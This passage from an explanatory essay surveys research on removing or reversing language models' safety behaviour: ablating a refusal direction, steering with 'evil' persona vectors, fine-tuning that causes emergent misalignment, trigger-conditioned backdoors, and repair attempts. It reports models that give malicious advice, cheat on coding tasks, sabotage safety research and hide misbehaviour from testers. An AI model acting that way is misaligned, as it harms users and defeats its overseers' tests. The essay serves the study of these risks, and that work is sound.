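Now take a harmful request at x = (5, 5). Its projection, the distance it reaches along the arrow, is r · x = 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7. Erasing the direction means subtracting that much of the arrow:

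x′ = x − (r · x) r = (5, 5) − 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6)

On paper, the point slides back parallel to the arrow until its projection is zero. A harmless request at (2, 1) has a projection of 2, and erasing the direction moves it to (0.8, −0.6) as well. The two requests differed only along the arrow, so they are now at the same point. Adding the full arrow to the harmless request instead moves it to (2, 1) + (3, 4) = (5, 5), where the harmful request started.

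Researchers call this erasure directional ablation. It removes one of the thousands of dimensions in a real model and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged. The model can therefore still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones if it also represents the difference in another direction.

### The 2024 experiment

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, tested chat models from five families, with between 1.8 billion and 72 billion weights. To find the direction that controls refusal, they needed only a small set of example requests and no examples of harmful answers. The models refused nearly all of 100 harmful test requests before the researchers erased the direction. Afterwards, refusals fell sharply and unsafe answers became common. When the researchers added the direction instead, the models refused harmless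 requests. Google's Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list three health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

An equivalent edit to the weights makes the erasure permanent. Arditi and colleagues estimate that this costs less than $5 of computing for a model with 70 billion weights.

They also used a second set of 159 harmful test requests to measure the attack success rate, the share of requests that a model answers harmfully. The system prompt affected the results very differently for two of the model families.

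| Model | Unaltered, with its standard system prompt | Direction erased, with the same prompt | Direction erased, without the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

Llama 2's standard prompt contains explicit safety guidelines and Qwen's is minimal, but further tests suggested that the wording alone does not explain the gap, and the two families may respond differently to system prompts. Either way, a Llama model that had lost its refusal direction could still refuse most harmful requests when its instructions covered safety, so it almost certainly still had some way of telling which requests were harmful. Such instructions give little protection against someone who has the weights,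 because that person also chooses the prompt.

The altered models stayed competent. In the largest model of each family, scores on tests of general knowledge, science and school mathematics changed by at most 1.5 points. The only consistent loss was a drop of 1.0 to 3.5 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Some of its questions concern conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to what models learn to refuse, so the drop may be a side effect of losing refusal.

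Arditi and colleagues say that their results may not apply to larger or proprietary models, and that they do not know what the refusal direction means. They named it after its effect, but it could represent "harm" or "danger". In that case, erasing it might leave the model unable to detect what was wrong with a request.

### More than one kind of refusal

Models also refuse for reasons unrelated to safety, such as when a question is too incomplete to answer. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) measured a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. In the Gemma model, the directions were typically between 53° and 66° apart, so they only partly overlapped.

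Adding any of the 11 directions had much the same effect. Refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together, as if the directions all controlled the same mechanism. But the style of refusal varied; the direction for incomplete requests produced short, confused replies, and some of the safety directions produced moral judgements.

Erasing the directions gave less uniform results. Without the main safety direction, refusals on safety grounds collapsed, but the models still turned down roughly 30% to 50% of requests they had other reasons to refuse. A direction averaged over all 11 kinds of refusal worked much more broadly, turning 70% to 87% of refusals in a common test pool into answers, compared with 2% to 14% for the safety direction alone. The 2% to 14% range is hard to reconcile with a collapse of safety refusals. Still, it is fairly clear that refusal has several components and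 that this offers little protection, because an attacker can average over a wider range of examples and again get one direction that removes most refusals.

Refusal also depends on the character the model is playing. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) made two models more compliant by steering, which means adding a multiple of a direction while a model runs. In Llama 3.1 8B, the direction for a compliant character lay about 100° from the refusal direction, so steering along it subtracted very little refusal directly. Yet the model's refusal rate on 313 forbidden requests fell from 97.4% to 1.6%. When the researchers steered the model and then erased the compliant direction, the rate returned to 96.8%. Erasing a random direction had no such effect. This suggests that the steered model still produced the signal to refuse, but the compliant character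 kept it from affecting the answer.

Only 42.2% of the steered model's responses genuinely complied, though, while another 56.2% were incoherent or otherwise degraded. A test that counted only refusals would have greatly overstated the intervention's danger.

### Whether the model still recognises harm

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined a model's activations at the last word of the user's request and again after the markers that close the user's turn. Requests grouped by whether they were harmful at the last word, even if the model went on to answer them, and by whether the model would refuse after the closing markers. These groupings gave one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal.

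The test of what each direction does added a question to the request, asking whether the request could cause harm. The model had to reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it could not, so recognising harm called for an agreeable reply and could be distinguished from refusing. Steering a harmless request along the harmfulness direction changed the reply from "No" to "Certainly", while steering it along the refusal direction generally left the reply at "No".

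The first result is more convincing than the second, because a model pushed toward refusal would also tend to write "No". But the first has not fully held up. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports a similar test in which the harmfulness direction flipped 33% of replies in a Qwen model with 14 billion weights. In Llama 3.1 8B, no flipped replies remained after a stricter comparison with random directions.

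Other evidence for the separation comes from jailbreaks, prompts written to get round a model's refusal. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied three types of successful jailbreak. Those that gave the model a persona suppressed the refusal signal and left the harmfulness signal intact. Those that reworded the request did the reverse, and those that disguised it as computer code suppressed both. Once the model began to write a harmful answer, the harmfulness signal came back, strongly for the first two types and more weakly for the third, but the model kept writing.

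Chua and colleagues found separate harmfulness and refusal directions in five model families. They trained two models to activate both directions together, which cut the average success rate of jailbreaks by more than three quarters. They assumed an attacker who can only write prompts, so the result is not evidence that the training would survive edits to the weights.

Reblitz-Richardson erased the refusal direction in OLMo-3 and then checked the model's moral judgement, which none of the experiments above did. Refusals fell from 25% to zero, while the model's moral judgement score went from 75% to 73%.

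The saved copies suggest that refusal separated so cleanly from moral knowledge because developers had in effect added it to a model that already had that knowledge. OLMo-3's directions for moral content formed during pre-training, and post-training rotated them once, by about 40°, without rebuilding them. The refusal direction was mostly new, about 81° from its closest equivalent in the base model, where 90° would mean no relation.

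There are two reasons for caution. OLMo-3 refused only a quarter of the test requests before the change, so it had little refusal to lose. In Llama 3.1 8B, erasing refusal reduced accuracy in moral judgement from 75% to 60.4%. Erasing random directions left it at about 74.7%, so the fall was not just general damage. In this model, refusal draws on a broader range of moral content, and removing it also removes some moral judgement. Even so, the model's judgement was worsened rather than inverted, since reversing every original verdict would have given a score of 25%.

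Removing a model's refusal also leaves its hazardous knowledge in place. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) used 3,668 multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology, chemistry and computer security. Two models refused a substantial share of the questions when the answer options were left out, but almost none when they were included. Given the options, the models were right about as often on the questions they had previously refused as on the others. Erasing the refusal direction hardly changed which option they picked, so the direction does not seem to carry any of the knowledge. The results also show that someone can sometimes get round refusal just by changing a question's format, without access to the model's internals.

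### Why this is removal and not inversion

A model without its refusal direction resembles the care assistant that brings whatever anyone orders. Arditi and colleagues report that, in preliminary experiments, removing this direction did not affect a model's personality or its behaviour outside refusal. More thorough tests would be welcome, but this is what one would expect from a change that removes only a veto.

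Even if a model's refusal were truly reversed, like the military governor's veto, someone else would still have to come up with the harmful request.

But a model that has lost only its refusals can still tell which of two plans would do more damage, an ability an inverted system would also need. In a language model, the closest equivalent to the shell-game robot's minus sign would be a direction for malice itself, which someone could amplify.

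### Whether malice can be turned up or down

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes directions of this kind for traits such as evil and sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users whether or not they are right. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) explains the method. The model answers the same questions under two opposite instructions, one to be evil and one to be harmless. A second model discards answers that are incoherent or out of character. The persona vector is the difference between the model's average activations for the two sets of remaining answers.

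Subtracting the vector while the model runs pushes it away from the trait, and adding the same vector pushes it towards the trait. Developers can also use the vector to check whether fine-tuning is making a model more malicious, or to find training examples that would. The dual-use argument about robots applies here almost unchanged, because a tool that can find malice to suppress it can also amplify it.

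Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted a working vector for evil from OLMo-3 after only 0.22% of pre-training, and a vector from that stage still steered the finished chat model. Safety training had weakened the trait without erasing it. This result did not fully hold in a second model, Apertus-8B, where vectors for evil extracted during most of pre-training had almost no effect on the finished version.

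Steering raised the OLMo-3 base model's average rating for evil from under 2 out of 100 to about 14. Ratings varied widely, so presumably most answers stayed mild while a few were openly malicious. The shell-game robot, by contrast, did the wrong thing in every published run.

Zhong and Li provide the best evidence that such traits work in both directions. They separately measured opposite traits, including evil and nurturing, and hostile and patient. Steering along the two directions in a pair had roughly mirror-image effects on the answers' hostility and emotional attentiveness, and the text stayed coherent. Neither direction was computed from the other, so the method did not guarantee this symmetry. The study tested two fairly small models and used another AI model to rate the answers.

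However, reversing a good trait does not reliably produce a bad one. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) had three models play 275 roles, from consultant to leviathan, and measured the direction in their activations that separates the default assistant from the other roles. Without steering, prompts that gave the models a harmful role drew harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time. Steering towards the assistant reduced this significantly, but steering away increased it only slightly. Steered far from the assistant, the models often became mystical and theatrical, and their answers got worse. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, so moving away from it can lead to either.

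The same direction was more useful for defence. Lu and colleagues raised the model's activity along the axis only when it fell below the normal range. In two of the models, this cut harmful answers by nearly 60% with no loss on tests of knowledge, mathematics, following instructions and emotional intelligence.

A direction's effect can also depend on the character the model is already playing. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), steering a model that had been instructed to be evil raised its evilness rating from 3.14 to 4.9, on a scale that starts at 1. The same steering left the default assistant at 1.02 at every strength. It did make the assistant comply with 45% of harmful requests, which looks like the effect of removing refusal. The direction seems to have strengthened whichever character was active, and it increased malice only when the prompt had already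 asked for it.

The name of a direction is only a hypothesis about what it does. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) found that a supposed sycophancy direction captured agreement in general, including agreement with users who were right. A developer who subtracted it to stop flattery could end up with a model that disagrees even with users who are right. An attacker faces the same problem, since a vector labelled "evil" might mostly make a model rude.

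Steering can invert a language model to a degree, but it is less dependable than changing a sign in a robot's code. The attacker has to find a direction that really corresponds to malice, then steer strongly enough to change the model's behavior without making its text incoherent. Fine-tuning can also produce malicious traits, and it does not require finding a direction first.

Researchers who publish these methods are open about the risk. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026), which presents a steering method for reducing toxic text, acknowledges that steering the same features the other way could produce it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, makes the same point about steering in general, but argues for responsible disclosure rather than restrictions on the research. Arditi and colleagues defended publishing by arguing that people could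 already strip the safeguards from open-weight models by fine-tuning, so a cheaper method did not change the overall risk much. That was a reasonable argument in 2024 for publishing a way to remove refusals. It is a weaker argument for publishing a vector for evil, which would give an attacker something that a model without refusals does not have.

All of these interventions require access to a model's activations or weights. The maker of a closed model can keep that access to itself, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can add a persona vector to strengthen a trait or subtract it to suppress the trait.

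## How does further training undo or overturn a model's values?

Steering a model requires access to its activations, but fine-tuning can require much less access. OpenAI, for example, has let customers upload training examples and has fine-tuned a copy of a closed model on them. This training changes the copy's weights, even though the customer never sees them.

The effect of further training depends on what kind of bad behaviour the training examples contain. If the assistant in the examples complies with harmful requests, the model learns to comply with them too, but otherwise stays much the same. If the assistant secretly harms a user who asked for something innocent, the model may start giving malicious responses, unprompted, on subjects the examples never mentioned, although it still refuses many harmful requests. This second change moves the model some way towards inversion, whereas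 the first only removes a safeguard. The two are easy to confuse because both models produce harmful text.

### Training a model to obey

By late 2023, users could fine-tune Meta's Llama models and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) warned that existing safeguards restricted what a model would do for its users, but did not cover the risks of letting users train it further.

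Such training can take very few examples. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers removed GPT-4's safeguards with 340 examples, few enough for one person to write by hand. The examples only have to teach the model to stop refusing, because it already learned about weapons and fraud in pre-training.

The 2023 paper found that fine-tuning on harmless, widely used datasets also weakened safety, though less than fine-tuning on harmful data did. According to the 2025 paper, earlier researchers traced the worst of this damage to examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats, and others found that training a model to reason at length could raise the risks even more. Perhaps lists do damage because compliant answers to harmful requests also tend to be written as numbered steps.

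By 2026, researchers were treating this erosion as a routine problem. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) produces it with three harmless tasks, then compares defences against it. The tasks are judging the tone of film reviews, solving school mathematics problems and sorting news stories by topic. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) looks for the same damage in fine-tuned models shared on the site Hugging Face. Its sample was chosen to include models that people had made unsafe on purpose and to favour well-documented ones, so it cannot establish how common the problem is among all shared models.

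This makes malicious tampering harder to detect. OpenAI screens customers' training data for explicitly harmful examples, but a customer who wanted to weaken GPT-4o could pass the screening with general-purpose data that an honest customer might also upload.

### Training a model on sabotage

Jan Betley, a researcher at the non-profit Truthful AI, and his colleagues discovered emergent misalignment by accident. They had trained models to write insecure code for a study of whether models can describe their own habits. The models described themselves as poorly aligned with human values, so the team checked whether this was true. Betley gave this account in a post that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *On Emergent Misalignment*.

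In the main experiment of *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. In each task, a user asked for ordinary programming help, and the assistant replied with code that contained a security flaw, without warning the user. GPT-4o rarely wrote insecure code before this training, but afterwards it did so on more than 80% of new tasks.

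The researchers then asked the model eight questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A separate copy of GPT-4o scored each answer for harm and filtered out incoherent ones. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, and the original never did. A fine-tuned version of the newer GPT-4.1 gave them about 50% of the time, while weaker models showed almost no effect. The fine-tuned GPT-4o's answers included claims that AI should enslave humans, praise for Nazi ideology, and advice to a user fed up with her husband to consider hiring a hitman.

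The team also trained models on other data to find out which feature of the examples caused this.

| Fine-tuning data | Answers to the unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| Insecure code that the user did not ask for | About 20% misaligned in GPT-4o and 50% in GPT-4.1 |
| Secure code for the same tasks | Almost none misaligned |
| The same insecure code, requested by the user for a legitimate purpose such as teaching | Almost none misaligned |
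| Obedience to harmful requests | No comparable misalignment |

The comparison between requested and unrequested code is the most informative, because the assistant writes exactly the same code in both and only the apparent reason for it differs. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the model learns from the assistant's perceived intent as well as from the code. The assistant appears helpful when the user has asked for flawed code, but not when it supplies that code without telling them about the flaw.

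In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) put the same questions to the control models, which were trained on requested code, but worded them to resemble the training requests. GPT-4.1 then gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, and GPT-4o only 0.3%. An innocent explanation in the training data still greatly reduces misalignment, but it doesn't always prevent it.

The model trained to obey harmful requests did so without becoming broadly malicious, while the models trained on insecure code that users hadn't asked for usually still refused explicit harmful requests. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, saw the same split in a Qwen model trained on reckless financial advice, which gave harmful answers to innocent questions but showed no strong change on a standard test of harmful requests. A developer who checks only whether a model still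 refuses such requests could therefore miss emergent misalignment.

### Numbers, bad advice and rewards

Fine-tuning can misalign a model even when the training data contains no harmful text. Betley and colleagues instructed a model to be "evil and misaligned", had it continue lists of numbers, and collected 14,927 sequences. Numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666 and 911, appeared often. The researchers then deleted the instruction and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the numbers alone. The resulting model was misaligned, especially when questions had the same format as the training examples. Fine-tuning on numbers from a model given no such instruction, or told to be helpful, had almost no effect.

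The experiment does not establish that the number 666 corrupted the model. In separate research on "subliminal learning", a model trained to love owls produced number sequences, and a second model trained on those sequences came to prefer owls too, even though no particular numbers are associated with owls. The evil numbers might likewise have carried a pattern that no person would notice, especially since GPT-4o both wrote them and learned from them.

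Fine-tuning on bad advice produces more misalignment than fine-tuning on numbers or code. Betley and colleagues report that other researchers found misalignment rates of up to 40% after fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports recommendations. OpenAI researchers obtained similar results with wrong answers about law, car maintenance and even mathematics. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) reports that subtly wrong answers led to slightly more misalignment than absurd ones.

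Wang and colleagues also produced misalignment without showing the model any bad text. They trained OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers on a single subject, and the model became misaligned on others. A reward is one number per answer, so it contains far less information than a written example. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that training can easily pick out general malice, perhaps because the model already has some internal representation of it.

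### The characters behind the change

Wang and colleagues looked for that representation with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Their autoencoder had 2.1 million features, each corresponding to a direction in the activations. They compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning, selected the 1,000 features whose average activity had risen the most, and steered the model with each one.

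Ten features had strong effects on misalignment. The strongest responded to speech by morally dubious characters in text like GPT-4o's training data, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others responded to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice. Adding the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. Some of the reasoning models named their new character, and one wrote before answering that it should adopt a "bad boy persona".

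In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering with a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in healthy models and brought misaligned ones almost back to normal. They also searched a million web documents for text that activated these features, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning seems to have strengthened characters the models had learned in pre-training, rather than creating new ones.

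Training on bad advice also weakens the model's usual assistant character. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) examines the features that became less active after such training, many of which relate to answering questions and giving sensible advice. Restoring the strongest of them brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model tested. But many of the features that best reduced misalignment did little harm when suppressed in an aligned model. This matches the earlier finding that steering a model away from its assistant character increases harmful answers only slightly. A model seems to become malicious only when something else takes the assistant's place.

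### Why the model does not stay narrowly bad

Training a model only on bad code can also change what it says about Nazis. This remains odd, because the simplest way to fit the training data would seem to be to sabotage code and change nothing else.

Anna Soligo and her colleagues argued in 2026 that this narrow solution is the harder one to learn. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) summarise the finding in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, writing that harmful fine-tuning moves a model more easily towards general misalignment than towards bad behaviour confined to one subject. Owain Evans, who supervised the original insecure-code project, gave a possible reason in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi (2026). Someone who is kind and honest about everything but secretly sabotages Python code would have a very strange personality, and pre-training text contains hardly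 anyone like that but plenty of people who are bad in many ways.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that before fine-tuning a model assigns a 99.89% probability to its assistant being helpful, 0.1% to it being malicious in general, and 0.01% to it being malicious only about code. A helpful assistant leaves an undisclosed flaw in 1% of its programs, and either malicious one does so every time. Each flawed program in the training data then makes the helpful character 100 times less likely relative to the malicious ones. After three such programs, the generally malicious character has a probability of about 91%, the narrowly malicious one has 9%, and the helpful one has less than 0.1%. However many flawed programs are added, the generally malicious character stays ten times as likely as the narrowly malicious one, because both write flawed code equally often.

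The same reasoning explains the requested code. If the user asks for a flaw, all three characters supply it, so the probabilities do not change.

Neural networks do not actually carry out this calculation, and Evans says that nobody has a full explanation. The real GPT-4o needed far more than three examples and still gave acceptable answers most of the time. But another of his team's experiments fits the idea well. They fine-tuned a model on 90 innocuous facts about one person's tastes, such as a fondness for Wagner, which together matched Adolf Hitler. None of the facts was political or identified him on its own. The model began to call itself Hitler and express his political views.

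### How far the malice spreads

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) argues that explanations based on evil characters go too far. The University of Chicago group fine-tuned six models on four harmful datasets, in 12 combinations, and tested them on 822 prompts from real chatbot users. For each prompt, they measured how far its activations in the original model were from those of the training data. The further away a prompt was, the less evil the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The correlation averaged −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ranking. They averaged the prompts in small groups and chose the best-performing layer of each model, which probably makes the correlation look stronger, but the pattern appeared in many layers.

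The form of the data mattered as well as its content. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, misalignment fell by about half on average. Askin and colleagues similarly found that malice spreads more easily to a new subject than to a new kind of task. A model trained to give bad medical advice is likely to give bad financial advice too, but less likely to write bad summaries. Some tasks also leave little room for malice, since it is hard to write a malicious summary of a page of mathematics that still makes sense.

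These results also cast doubt on the idea of a single direction for misalignment. Soligo and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained on different bad data had nearly the same direction, mostly less than 37° apart. Li and colleagues found this only among datasets with a similar format. In one model, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice averaged about 40° apart, while those for medical advice and insecure code averaged about 92°, which means they were essentially unrelated. Erasing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned, so developers can't count on one vector to fix every case.

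Li and colleagues reject the persona explanation because a model told to play an evil character is evil regardless of how close the prompt is to training data. This is good evidence that fine-tuning does not give the model an evil persona in every context, but weaker evidence against one that appears only in some. Dubiński and colleagues describe their own models as having such "conditional personas", which seems to fit both sets of results best.

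### Whether good traits are tangled together

Some people welcomed the discovery that teaching a model one bad habit can give it others. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, called it "*possibly* the best AI news of 2025 so far" in a comment that Mowshowitz reproduces. He took it to mean that training had linked good things inside the model, from secure code to decent politics, to a central sense of good and evil. If so, developers could improve one part of a model's values and the rest would improve too. Daniel Eth and Maxwell Tabarrok drew the same conclusion, and Mowshowitz leaned towards it.

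Others thought the same connection between a model's values could be used to change them all at once. Mowshowitz himself described it as an "evil switch" that someone could flip by accident or on purpose, and pointed out that whoever releases an open-weight model may in effect be releasing its evil version as well. Alex Turner of Google DeepMind already believed that good behaviour generalised, so the only news to him was an unexpected way for it to fail. The law professor Peter Salib said that people should be worried. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) describes both an easy way for bad actors to misalign a model broadly and a chance to teach safety features that generalise well.

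Yudkowsky's initial optimism was limited. He thought the link between good behaviors might keep weaker AIs useful for longer, but did not expect it to survive in a superintelligence. *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, part of the online supplement to his book with Nate Soares, calls the finding a positive but minor update. It expresses doubt that the model's "goodness" direction matches real goodness, and says a little tuning can make such models profess virtue or vice.

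Evans expects some symmetry, with narrow training on very ethical behaviour also making a model more ethical in general. But these broad effects help an attacker more than a developer, because almost any kind of bad behaviour will do for someone who wants a bad model, while developers want a specific kind of good behaviour nearly every time. If one in a thousand of a chatbot's billion users met with serious malice from it, that would be a million people.

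### How far training can repair the damage

The best evidence that good behaviour spreads comes from attempts to repair misaligned models. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that had learned to write insecure code and trained it on secure code. After 35 steps, with about 120 examples, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, which amounted to a single ambiguous case. Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% misaligned. Askin and colleagues brought misalignment close to zero in several smaller models by training them on good examples of almost any task on almost any subject. But all these models had behaved well before they were corrupted, so the repair may have restored their earlier behaviour more than it taught them anything new.

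The repair was also less complete than these figures suggest. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of bad behaviour in Wang and colleagues' model had not returned to normal after 180 steps. Training on health advice removed the model's general malice, but left more of the insecure coding that had caused it than training on secure code did.

Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, measured a much weaker recovery. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, then retrained them on correct versions, and rated their harmfulness from 0 to 1.

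| Models | Before any fine-tuning | After harmful data | After corrected data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, average of three sizes | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Code, average of three sizes | 0.07 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Trivia, largest model only | not given separately | 0.80 | 0.18 |

Part of the difference comes from the test. Vaugrante and colleagues used prompts written to provoke abuse, generated ten answers to each and counted only the worst. A model that misbehaves in one answer out of ten would score well on an average but poorly on this measure. The worst answer in ten is a reasonable concern for a chatbot with many users.

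Rapid recoveries can also be misleading. Rao and colleagues trained their Qwen model on reckless financial advice, then on sound advice, then on reckless advice again. The model seemed to recover within 40 examples and to resist the second round of reckless advice. But the sound answers were much longer than the reckless ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the sudden recovery disappeared, and they could misalign the repaired model again. The model had apparently been responding partly to the length of the answers.

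The choice of repair data matters too. Epifano (2026) found in *Correct, Don't Delete* that a short round of training on corrected medical answers worked better than the same amount of general chat, even when the corrections covered different medical questions from those that had caused the damage. If the developer catches the bad examples before training, correcting them also works better than deleting them.

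Models deliberately trained to be unsafe may be harder to restore. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026), training on one widely used set of human preferences lowered a Llama 3.1 model's unsafety score only from 0.74 to 0.63. After several rounds of corruption and repair, the score settled at about 0.77, and neither process changed it much. Training on the original harmful dataset with its preferences swapped worked best, but it did not simply reverse the dataset's effects.

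### Malice that waits for a cue

A repaired model can also pass its tests and still misbehave in other contexts. Dubiński and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation, after which it gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions. When they used a system prompt to make it format its answers like Python code, the rate rose about tenfold, to 0.41%. That is still low, but the original GPT-4o's rate was zero.

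Mixing good examples with bad ones during training hid much more misalignment than adding the good ones afterwards. A GPT-4o trained on 90% insecure code and 10% harmless conversation gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time, but did so 25% of the time when the questions used the Python format. In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. The fish recipes, a fifth of the total, contained something poisonous. The model gave sensible suggestions to a user who was bored on a road trip, but gave misaligned ones 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, a topic few safety testers would think to ask about.

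A third remedy is to include an instruction to behave badly in the training. The instruction explains the bad behaviour, so the training is less likely to change the model's character. Dubiński and colleagues found that this remedy also left cues that could bring the malice back. One system prompt that did so in GPT-4.1 told it not to be afraid to offend people who are politically correct, in nearly the same words as Grok's instructions in July 2025. The same prompt did not make an unaltered GPT-4.1 misaligned. This supports the suspicion that something in Grok's training made its instructions so damaging, though nobody outside xAI knows what that was.

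Attackers can use such cues deliberately. Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code only when a request contained a particular trigger, and these models were misaligned only when the trigger was present. An attacker who chose the trigger would have a model that behaved well for everyone else, including its testers.

### How close this comes to inversion

These models partly meet the test of aiming at harm, because they behave maliciously on many subjects without being asked to. But they are much less consistent than the shell-game robot. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave acceptable answers to four-fifths of a small set of questions that researchers had hand-picked, and even GPT-4.1 did so for about half. A care assistant that behaved like this GPT-4o would bring the resident her soup on most days and occasionally recommend the peanut noodles. She would be in less danger than with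 a fully inverted assistant, but she might trust it for longer.

People disagreed about what had been reversed. Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of Twitch, thought the model was inverting the specific prohibitions it had learned. Mowshowitz replied that nobody had needed to prohibit many of its new bad behaviours, and that its training had presumably never banned the evil numbers. He thought the model had turned against norms in general, and that a true inversion would look different. The evidence favours Mowshowitz, since a model that had reversed its safety training would readily comply with harmful requests, and this one usually refuses them. Models that never had safety training can also become misaligned in the same way.

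The malice is also unfocused. Betley and colleagues call it "diffuse" and "non-goal-directed", and Mowshowitz describes a model that says whatever sounds most evil at the time. A model with an inverted evaluation function would pick the most harmful action available, and announcing a plan to enslave humanity is usually not that action. There are signs that more capable models can pursue harm more deliberately. Evans describes a model that Anthropic trained in a realistic setting, where it learned to cheat on coding tasks. When Anthropic's researchers used it to help with real safety research, it made a reasonable attempt to sabotage the work.

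Fine-tuning gives a saboteur less predictable results than changing a sign in a robot's code. Vanderelst and Winfield knew exactly what their change would do, whereas AI safety researchers whom Evans's team surveyed before publication found the insecure-code results highly surprising. But the robot's saboteur had to find the right line of code and get permission to edit it, while someone fine-tuning a language model needs only a file of bad examples and does not have to know where in the model its values are.

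## Does stronger safety training make the inverted model worse?

To train a model to avoid harm, developers have to teach it something about what harm is. West and Aydin (2024), in *The AI Alignment Paradox*, argue that an attacker can exploit this knowledge. Developers often define good behaviour as the absence of bad behaviour, so a model that has thoroughly learned one has also learned the other. Once training has isolated the distinction between good and bad from everything else the model has learned, an attacker could reverse it through "sign-inversion" without changing the model's other abilities.

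The strongest version of the claim is that inversion is easy and that it does more harm the better the model has learned what to avoid. This is plausible for the care assistant. Reversing rough scores for each lunch might only get the resident a meal she dislikes, while reversing scores that account for every trace of peanut gets her the most dangerous meal in the kitchen.

West and Aydin think an attacker might not need to alter the model. An autocratic state could put its own website in front of a foreign chatbot and have a second model rewrite each answer to fit the state's views. They expect better-aligned chatbots to make this easier, because they would provide clearer examples of how the two sets of values differ. But this would redirect the chatbot's answers, and it seems to depend more on how well the chatbot writes than on how good its values are. Their article is an opinion piece,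 so the evidence has to come from other sources.

### What the reward formula predicts

The toy case with a reversed reward illustrates the claim simply. Rewards of +1 for the harmless answer and −1 for the harmful one cut harmful answers from 10% to 1.5%, and the negated rewards raised harmful answers to 45%. Now suppose the developers double the rewards to +2 and −2.

| | Harmless answer | Harmful answer |
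|---|---|---|
| Base model | 90% | 10% |
| Correct reward, before rescaling | 0.9 × e^2 = 6.650 | 0.1 × e^(−2) = 0.014 |
| Correct reward, final probability | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| Negated reward, before rescaling | 0.9 × e^(−2) = 0.122 | 0.1 × e^2 = 0.739 |
| Negated reward, final probability | 14.2% | 85.8% |

The trained model is now about seven times safer than before, and the negated one is nearly twice as harmful.

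However, in this comparison the attacker starts again from the base model. Training with the doubled reward multiplied the odds of a harmless answer by e^4, or about 55. If the attacker starts from the finished model instead, training with an equally strong negated reward and a KL penalty for drifting from that model divides those odds by 55. This only returns the model to the base model's rate of 10% harmful answers.

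Stronger safety training even helps against this attacker. A negated reward of 2 would raise the more weakly trained model from 1.5% to 45%, but the more strongly trained one only from 0.2% to 10%. The formula therefore supports the claim only if the attacker has the base model and a score as good as the developers'.

### Emulated disalignment

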